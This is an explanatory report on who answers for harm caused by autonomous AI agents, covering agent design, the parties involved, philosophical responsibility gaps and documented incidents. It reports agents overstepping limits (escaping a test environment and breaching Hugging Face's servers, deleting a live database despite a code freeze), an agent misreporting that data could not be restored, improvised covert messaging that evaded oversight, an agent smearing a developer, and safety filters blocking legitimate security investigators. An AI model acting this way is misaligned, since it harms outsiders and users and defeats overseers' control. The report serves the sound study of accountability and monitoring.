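# Accountability for harm caused by autonomous AI agents, and whether secure-development frameworks still apply

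## What an AI agent is and what it means to answer for harm

An AI agent is a computer system, built on an AI model, that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, with little human direction at each step. Organisations use agents to write code, handle customer requests, make bookings and maintain computer systems. Agents sometimes cause harm by deleting data, making wrong payments or opening a path into somebody else's network. Accountability for that harm is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain it and bear its consequences. This duty is hard to assign because several companies usually supply the parts of an agent, and often nobody at any of them chose the harmful act.

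Software companies can already follow published sets of practices, called secure-development frameworks, for keeping security flaws out of programs. These frameworks put people in charge of particular jobs and were written when people wrote the code. The other half of the subject is how well they work when an agent writes the code, or when the agent is itself the software that does the damage.

### How an agent works

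Definitions of "agent" vary from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four criteria for inclusion without trying to settle the definition. A system must work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level objective through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls on its own), make changes in its surroundings, and handle instructions that leave things open. A plain chatbot does not meet the requirement to change its surroundings. It usually causes harm through a person who acts on its text, for instance by running bad code it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

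Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A model alone cannot take actions such as deleting a file. The surrounding software carries out these actions by running tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service, when the model's output calls for them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the resulting cycle of model output and tool use in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents use the same basic loop.

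In an invented example of this loop, an administrator at a web-hosting company types an instruction to tidy up a server that is nearly full. The surrounding software combines this goal with some standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the machine, and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns a request to list the largest folders. The software runs that command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back. The result includes a very large folder that nobody has opened for a year, and the model returns a request to delete it. The software deletes the folder, which held a customer's archive, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model, instead of making another request, returns a message telling the user that the server has plenty of room.

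In an ordinary clean-up script, a programmer writes a line that deletes temporary files older than 30 days, and anyone who can read code can tell beforehand what the script will do. With the agent, people wrote the loop, the list of tools and the instruction, but nobody wrote a line about the customer's folder. The model generated that step during the run from the goal and the folder listing. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on liability for agents, describes the route to the goal as not pre-programmed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that identical prompts can lead to different actions. It also gives an example of an agent meeting its goal in the wrong way. An agent told to keep a system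 running might switch off security updates because they force a restart.

Even when nobody chose such an act, people chose the settings that made it possible. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it sets its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. People configure both. The deletion on the server could happen only because the agent had permission to delete customers' folders and no rule required a person to approve deletions. IMDA lists permanent deletion among the actions that call for such a rule. Much of the argument over accountability is about how far these earlier choices make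 people answerable for the harm.

### The parties around an agent

Five parties matter in most cases. The model developer trains the model. The same company or another one builds the software around it, also called scaffolding or a harness. The deployer configures the agent, gives it access and puts it to work. The user sets it a task. The injured third party suffers the harm, and may have no contract with any of the others. The five differ a good deal in how much of the agent they can see and how much they can control it.

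| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Calls to the model, and the customer account behind them | The model's training, and who may use it |
| Maker of the surrounding software | The design of the loop and the built-in tools; records of particular runs only if the product sends them back | The loop, the built-in tools, the default rules on approval |
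| Deployer | The agent's permissions and settings, and the logs on the deployer's own systems | Access, tools, approval rules, and whether the agent runs at all |
| User | The task, any requests for approval, the final message | The wording of the task, and sometimes the approval of single steps |
| Injured third party | The damage, and perhaps the agent's outward behaviour | Almost nothing beforehand |

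These are roles, and one organisation can hold several. OpenAI trains models and also makes Codex, and a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both maker and deployer. There can also be more parties in the chain, as IMDA counts platform providers and the suppliers of individual tools separately. Control can be divided even within a single product. Bolin explains that the restrictions Codex places on file and network access cover only its own command-line tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Staufer and colleagues found little variety among model suppliers, with nearly all of their 30 agents relying on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

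*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of the system or controls the whole chain. The gap is widest between the model developer and the injured party. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this gap for someone investigating an unknown agent. The investigator can see the agent's outside actions but not the model calls behind them, while the company hosting the model can see the calls and the accounts but not the outside actions. Neither can connect the agent to an account from its own observations.

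The parties in the middle also depend on others. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a company building an agent on someone else's model needs information from that supplier about how the model behaves and where it fails. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that users may struggle to notice a defect in an agent and may be unable to repair one they do notice. They also note that providers cannot anticipate every way customers will use the product. IMDA says deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, but concedes that agents from outside suppliers can be difficult to observe and control.

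An AI agent can harm someone who neither instructed nor configured it, as a small case from Australia shows. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

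### Four senses of "responsible"

In everyday speech, "responsible" can refer to several different relations, so it is ambiguous to ask whether the gym-goer or the assistant was responsible for the lost place. Arguments about agents go wrong when people switch between these relations. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them using a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The example of the deleted archive on the server shows how four of them differ.

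Being causally responsible for harm means only having helped to bring it about. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The administrator's instruction, the wide permission, the missing approval rule and the model's output all meet this test, as does the missing backup if the loss is permanent. The agent itself can also be a cause in this sense. The test doesn't rank the causes, so an inquiry can start with it but should not stop there.

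Moral responsibility requires more. According to Porter and colleagues, a person must have been a cause of the harm and must have been able to act otherwise and to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or of an ordinary standard of care for others. The administrator may have had no idea that the agent could reach customers' folders, but the engineer who granted the access perhaps ought to have known. Porter and colleagues hold that the agent itself cannot be morally responsible, because a system that cannot choose to refrain from what it does is not a moral agent. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that such systems lack consciousness or understanding. When no human is morally responsible either, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

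Accountability concerns what happens after harm occurs. The standard definition comes from political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough on its own. Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean deserving blame. Bovens's sense suits agents better, because the hosting company can owe its customer an explanation on the morning after the deletion, long before anyone knows whether a member of staff was at fault.

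Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The customer might claim for breach of contract or for negligence. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even after taking reasonable care. A company can therefore be liable when nobody in it did anything blameworthy, and a person who plainly did can escape liability if the law placed no duty on them.

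Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability for harm. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same classification to safety-critical systems, makes an exception for vicarious responsibility, where one party answers for another without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. The two positions are compatible in that case, because the employee caused the harm and the law makes the employer liable for it. An AI agent fits this pattern less well. It is not a legal person and has no legal duties to breach, so strictly it commits no wrong for which another party could be vicariously liable.

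### What a secure-development framework is for

Hart's classification also includes role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues regard a legal duty of this kind as a condition of liability, and a moral duty or standard as a condition of blame. Much of what secure-development frameworks do is set out such tasks and duties.

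The best-known secure-development framework in the United States is the *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards. It is meant to reduce the number of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) in released software, limit the damage from those that remain, and remove their root causes so that they do not return. Its practices range from preparing the organisation to responding to vulnerabilities after release. NIST intends them as a starting point for each organisation to adapt, not as a checklist.

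NIST drew partly on documents from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's newer work covers generative AI, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer organisations to it for an up-to-date list of what can go wrong with agents.

Neither body decides who pays for a harm, but following their guidance gives a court or regulator people to question after an incident and documents to ask them about. An organisation that follows it gives people defined security duties, has somebody check code before release, and records what the software contains and where it came from. Frameworks can also inform the legal test. Interface notes that courts look to industry standards and best practices when they judge whether a party took reasonable care, so a firm that ignored a well-known practice may have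 a harder case to defend. The SSDF also gives software producers and their customers a common vocabulary, which a buyer can write into a purchase contract.

### The agent as author and the agent as product

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, reasoning that an agent is an IT system like any other. They also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the agent's job.

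Suppose the hosting company in the lost archive example had instead used a coding agent, which writes, tests and changes software. The agent writes a clean-up script with a mistake in a folder name. An engineer approves the script, and a month later it deletes the customer's files. In this version the agent is the author of the software, but the damage is done by an ordinary program that people had time to read, test or hold back. Practices for checking code apply to that program regardless of who or what wrote it, though practices that rely on training the author, or on asking the author what a line is for, are harder to apply.

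In the original version, the agent is the product, and its own behaviour does the harm. No reviewer could have found the deletion in the code, because it did not exist until the model generated it. A review would have found a loop and a set of tools, all working as designed. The joint guidance describes a similar case, in which a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A defender of the frameworks can rightly answer that the excessive permission was itself a security flaw, which a good review would have caught. That answer covers a fair number of such cases, but not those where the agent needs the permission for its proper work and uses it on the wrong folder.

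A framework can therefore cover an agent as an author of code but not as a product, or the reverse. How the agent is labelled does not settle which case applies. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes, but its tool calls also change the user's machine while it works. If a coding agent wipes a live database while fixing a bug, it causes that harm as a product, even though the company acquired it to write code.

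## Who answered in recorded cases: the Hugging Face intrusion and two smaller incidents

The best-documented case of an agent harming an outsider involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models got out of an internal test environment, reached the internet and broke into the live systems that run Hugging Face's service. The test measured hacking skill, and the agents were looking for its answers. Nobody at OpenAI told them to leave the test environment. Both companies have since published long accounts, so it is possible to tell who explained the harm, who could have prevented it and who has paid for it so far.

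### An intrusion with no known owner

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent had run the entire attack. Its logs held more than 17,000 events. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, the keys and passwords that its services use, but no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. It did not know which AI model the agent ran on, but guessed that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both guesses assumed a human attacker, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

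According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, an internal security alert led OpenAI staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Linking the agents to the breach required records from both companies. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the attack.

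Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, draws on a timeline that Hugging Face released on 27 July, which puts the attack between 9 and 13 July and counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The successful actions went further than the first disclosure suggested. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and its staff messaging platform. Some private data ended up in public datasets on the site. The agents altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a release.

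Other details changed as the investigations went on. OpenAI's first statement described the more capable of the two models it mentioned as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release and had since locked away. The same update added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face clarified that the agents had not hacked Modal, a cloud-computing company. As Forlini explains, they had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured.

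### The chances to stop it

OpenAI chose the task, the models and the setting. To measure the most the models could do, it ran them with weaker safeguards than its customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report on 26 August, adds that some of the tasks may have had no solution and that the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Other parties contributed through previously unknown flaws in another supplier's product and in Hugging Face's own systems, and through credentials that users had left in public view.

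OpenAI had at least three warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a service meant for something else, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same hacking test. They also noticed the improvised messaging, but the on-call staff said the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know how significant the messaging was, although staff below them had already seen it twice.

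No one instructed the agents to act as they did, but people controlled the testing throughout. Staff decided on 27 June to let a run continue, and OpenAI restarted the tests in July. Neither decision looks reckless given what those people seem to have known. The failure was that what the May team and the June responders had learned did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its August post that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that OpenAI fell short of a standard.

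OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have caught the agents by reading the reasoning its models write out before they act, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company had by then used hindsight to improve its monitors.

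### What OpenAI accepted and what Hugging Face asked for

OpenAI never disputed that the agents were its own. On the day of the announcement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a statement about "a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that executives were pressing for a fuller account and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out 36 days after the first admission.

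In the August post, OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred" and accepted that it had handled early warnings badly. It also delayed its own work by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and who may stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or the company expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule would have made pausing the default on 27 June, when the on-call staff instead needed a reason to stop the run.

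OpenAI explained a good deal, but mostly voluntarily, and accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that OpenAI had to answer to. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. These reviewers could ask questions and criticise, but they had no power to penalise OpenAI. The August post lists its author as "OpenAI", names no employee and offers no compensation.

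Hugging Face's clearest public request concerned the safety filters on commercial AI models rather than money. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with these models, but the filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face said it was passing this complaint on to the providers. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams less restricted models. This was useful but did not quite address the complaint, because the models that had blocked the work were Anthropic's, according to Forlini.

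Hugging Face also quickly absolved OpenAI of bad intent. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI's announcement included his thanks for the collaboration. The companies had reason to stay on good terms, since OpenAI was already a customer. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and called in outside specialists.

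The outcome of the report to law enforcement is unclear. When OpenAI came forward, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A week later, the FBI declined to comment to Forlini.

### Lawsuits from people who were not hacked

The lawsuits that followed in California came from other parties. On 29 September a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST argues that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that employees or officers caused this either knowingly or through wilful blindness. It says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. It relies on California's law against unfair business practices and wants a court order against further unauthorised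 access. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that the law needs a way to trace such harms to a responsible person or company.

ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports LASST's allegation that roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI called the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

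California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may well be true, but it is a better argument about fairness than a defence, because a whole industry can be careless at once. Whether either suit can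 succeed depends on how courts treat fault when nobody directed the act.

A coalition of 15 states has separately demanded more openness from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the model as "released" in July. OpenAI says it did not release the model. The difference could matter because rules about products on the market may not cover a prototype inside a laboratory.

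Neither California case, as reported, would compensate Hugging Face. LASST wants OpenAI to change its behaviour, and the state wants that and OpenAI's profits as well. If the suits succeed, OpenAI will answer to the public for the risk it created, but any compensation for Hugging Face would have to come from a private agreement.

### Anthropic and the European Commission

Anthropic said that one of its Claude models also reached the internet during testing that summer and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its July update, OpenAI said that its models had also accessed a few accounts during other evaluations. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of further possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. That figure probably mixes trivial and serious events, and is little help in estimating how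 many outsiders were harmed.

The European Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. The office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and has had the power to investigate and fine them since 2 August 2026.

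On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. As Stanciuc summarises the report, proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and a fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both sets of agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures. If it does not, an agent could do serious damage to outsiders before the strictest European rules applied to its developer.

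### The Replit database and the gym waiting list

A year before the intrusion, a coding agent did much simpler damage to its own user. Replit sells a service in which an agent builds an application and the company hosts it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying the service and posting about it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had told the agent to do nothing without his approval. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restoration worked when he tried it.

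Lemkin's freeze was a precaution that a careful manager would take with a human programmer. It failed because it was only text in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered publicly within days. He called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

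With these fixes, Masad in effect admitted that Replit could have prevented the loss more easily than its customer could. It was also easy for Replit to answer for the loss, because it had built the agent's surrounding software, hosted the database, and had a paying customer with a large audience. A less visible customer might have waited longer for a reply.

The Australian gym case had almost none of these advantages. An assistant making early bookings for a user allegedly removed another customer from a waiting list. That customer had no dealings with the user or the assistant's supplier, and may have been unable to tell that an agent was involved. The gym ran the list, so it could presumably have put the customer back, but its only contribution to the harm was a booking system that allowed the change. The user stood to gain from the early bookings.

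| | Hugging Face, 2026 | Replit, 2025 | Australian gym, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | OpenAI, with a test of hacking skill | Lemkin, who wanted an application | The user, who wanted class bookings |
| Who gave access | OpenAI, to the test environment; nobody to Hugging Face | Replit's product, which let the agent change live data | Probably the user, to a booking account; nobody to other customers' places |
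| Who could have stopped it | OpenAI staff, after the warnings in May, June and July | Replit, by keeping the agent away from live data | The gym, by enforcing its limits; the user or the assistant's supplier, by requiring approval |
| Who bore the loss | Hugging Face, and account holders on other services | Lemkin, until he restored the data | The displaced customer |
| Who paid | Hugging Face for its clean-up and OpenAI for its own; no known payment between them | Replit, which offered a refund | No known payment |

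The two victims who were offered remedies already had business relationships with the companies that offered them, and the size of the loss did not decide who got one. Lemkin recovered his data, and Replit offered him a refund because he was a customer and it wanted to keep its other customers. Hugging Face lost far more and received technical help from a company it already did business with. The gym-goer lost the least and had no relationship with anyone responsible for the assistant. A person in that position depends on the law, or on the gym's goodwill, to get the place back.

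## Why responsibility becomes unclear: control, foresight and many contributors

In each of these incidents, people made choices that allowed the harm, but nobody seems to have chosen it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone deserves blame in such cases. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and most later writers start from his argument.

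### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with machines that do not learn, where responsibility lies with whoever has control. The manufacturer describes in the operating manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it that way accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is alone to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

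Learning machines upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift has no defect in the usual sense, because it learns by trial and error and has to make some errors along the way. The manufacturer could not have predicted this particular error, and nobody in the building ordered it. The argument behind the example has four steps:

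1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on its training and on the circumstances it meets, as well as on what its maker wrote and its operator ordered.
3. Such machines will therefore do some harm that nobody was in a position to predict or prevent.
4. Nobody can fairly bear responsibility for that harm.

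Matthias expected the gap to widen because he thought society would not give up machines that can do work that simpler ones cannot. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but they need separate treatment here because courts have their own tests of what a defendant should have foreseen.

### The argument applied to an agent

The hosting company's clean-up agent, which deleted a customer's archive, had a goal and broad access, so it makes a fair test.

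Blame seems to require both control and knowledge, but with an agent, different people may have them. The model's developer may know how often the model proposes destructive commands but does not control the permissions on this server. The engineer who set those permissions may have known little about the model. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, argue that accountability needs at least one person with both decisive control and an informed understanding of what the system will do. The hosting company may have had no such person, although it could have created the role.

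The claim about learning fits current agents less well. Matthias's lift rewrote its own settings while in service, whereas most current agents run on a model whose training ended before release. The hosting company's agent would have run on the same model the next day, but its behaviour still varied with circumstances because everything it read went into the prompt. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists several reasons why an agent may depart from what its user asked, including errors, misalignment (aims that differ from those its makers intended) and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads. The second step therefore still holds, but for a different reason. A company can test a fixed model before release, which was not possible with a lift that kept changing, but the tests cover only the circumstances that somebody thought to try.

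Most of the disagreement is about how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Anyone who knew that the agent could delete customers' files could have predicted that it might delete the wrong ones, even though nobody could have predicted that it would delete this folder on this day. Matthias requires the more precise prediction. He considers the reply that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, but rejects it because a statistic does not guarantee against error. This standard is too strict. Nobody excuses a driver for speeding past a school just because the driver could not know which child might step into the road.

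Under the looser standard, the engineer who gave the agent access to customers' folders could foresee enough to deserve some blame. Matthias's conclusion still holds, but only for harm that nobody had reason to expect and harm that happens even though everyone took sensible precautions. Fewer harms fall into the first group as incidents become public. In 2025 most companies would have thought it far-fetched that an agent might break into another firm to find the answers to a test, but no AI laboratory can say that since the Hugging Face intrusion.

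### Blame for the risk and blame for the outcome

In a footnote, Matthias acknowledges that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". Sceptics about the responsibility gap consider it the main point, because anyone who knowingly releases an unpredictable system chose to put other people's interests at risk. They can be held responsible for that choice even if they could not predict what the system would do.

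Sceptics doubt the responsibility gap for different reasons. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that the ordinary practice of holding one another responsible is flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs (2022) thought defenders of the gap had explained neither exactly when it arises nor why it would be bad. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argued that either the harm is blameless, as some accidents are, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators who let a machine operate at an unacceptable level of risk.

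Commentators on agents often make a similar argument. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* says the danger comes from people giving increasingly capable systems increasingly consequential permissions. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports a September survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, in which 72% of a panel of AI experts expected governance to fail if it treats agents as making their own decisions. Panellist Amit Shah, a software executive, said the phrase "autonomous decision maker" enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

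The usual reply is that blame for taking a risk is different from blame for the result. Suppose two hosting companies give the same agent the same careless permissions. One loses a customer's archive and the other, by luck, loses nothing. They took the same risk, so they deserve the same blame for it, regardless of the loss. If there is no other blame, nobody is to blame for the loss itself. Philosophers call this puzzle moral luck. It also applies to careless drivers, so a sceptic can fairly say that agents have added nothing to it.

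The sceptics' case is weaker where the risk was reasonable. Suppose the hosting company had tested its agent, restricted its access and kept backups, but the agent still found an unlikely way to do damage. Then nobody has a wrongful risk to answer for. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would count this as a blameless harm, like Matthias's example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, where society bears the loss. Those who believe in responsibility gaps find the comparison unconvincing when the agent has done something that would plainly be a wrong if a person did it, such as ruining somebody's reputation. The two sides disagree about whether the victim of an agent, unlike the victim of a sandstorm, is right to look for an apology, and more facts about agents are unlikely to settle this.

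Holding "whoever releases the system" responsible is also difficult in practice, because the phrase can mean the model developer, the maker of the surrounding software or the deployer, and each can blame the others. A developer may add that its model is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that it cannot answer for every use. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this defence puzzling, since good uses do not obviously cancel responsibility for harmful ones. They accept that the defence is sometimes persuasive and identify six factors that explain when. For an agent, responsibility should depend a good deal on whether the harm came from something specific to the deployer's system, such as its folder layout, or from a tendency that the developer could have measured before release.

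*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the philosopher John Danaher's view that responsibility gaps can be desirable when they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. This might apply to hospital staff deciding which of two patients gets the last bed, but it offers little to a customer who has lost their files.

The sceptics are therefore right about many of the harms that agents cause, including the server deletion as first described. The remaining cases are those in which everyone was careful. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) similarly argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder legal questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

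### Four gaps instead of one

Even when somebody deserves blame, other kinds of responsibility can be missing. In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarizes their scheme. Three of the gaps concern harm that has already happened, and the fourth concerns preventing harm.

The culpability gap, which is the one Matthias had in mind, arises when no human can legitimately be blamed. In the example of the careful hosting company, the engineer granted only the access the job required and the administrator gave a sensible instruction, but the agent still caused a loss.

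In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others why something happened. An incident in February 2026 shows how this might arise. An AI agent submitted code to an open-source software project, and after a developer rejected it, the agent published a personalised smear piece about him (HIIG, *The bot that bit back*, 2026). The developer could reasonably ask why. Whoever ran the agent could show him its instructions and a record of its steps, but might not know the reason either. Blaming that person for carelessness would not explain why the agent did it.

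A public accountability gap leaves citizens without an explanation from a public body. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to process claims, and the agent closes a family's claim after misreading a document. Officials can see that the claim is closed but cannot explain why to the family or to the elected council that oversees the office, so the council has no explanation to judge. This gap is worse in one respect than a similar gap at a private company, because benefits claimants cannot go elsewhere, as dissatisfied customers often can.

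The active responsibility gap exists before any harm, when nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. OpenAI's response to its early warnings is close to an example, because what some staff had noticed did not reach the people who could have acted on it. A company can close this gap by changing who receives warnings and who may act on them, without settling philosophical questions about blame. Closing it also prevents harm, so it is the most useful of the four gaps to work on.

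### Many hands and the responsibility cascade

OpenAI's lapse was largely organisational, and similar failures happened long before AI agents existed. Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society* applied the "problem of many hands", a concept from political theory, to software. When many people contribute to a product, those closest to an accident are often not those who made the decisions behind it. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in its design, its software and the response to early complaints. Nissenbaum also identified other barriers to accountability, including the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and a headline about an AI model that "went rogue" encourages both.

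The problem of many hands and Matthias's gap can look alike to an injured person, who in either case finds nobody willing to accept responsibility, but they have different causes. Matthias describes a harm that nobody could sufficiently control or foresee. With many hands, several people may each have had some control and foresight, and it is hard to work out who did what and how much it mattered. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) treats a gap and a diffusion of responsibility as separate properties.

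Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the responsibility gap attributed to new AI systems reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency. The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports him, because several people at OpenAI each had part of the knowledge needed to stop it, however surprising the agents' behaviour was. If he is right, remedies that already work on organisations, such as giving named people defined duties and holding the company answerable as a whole, should work here too. They would work less well on an agent that no organisation claims. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that searching for a responsible owner in such cases may be futile.

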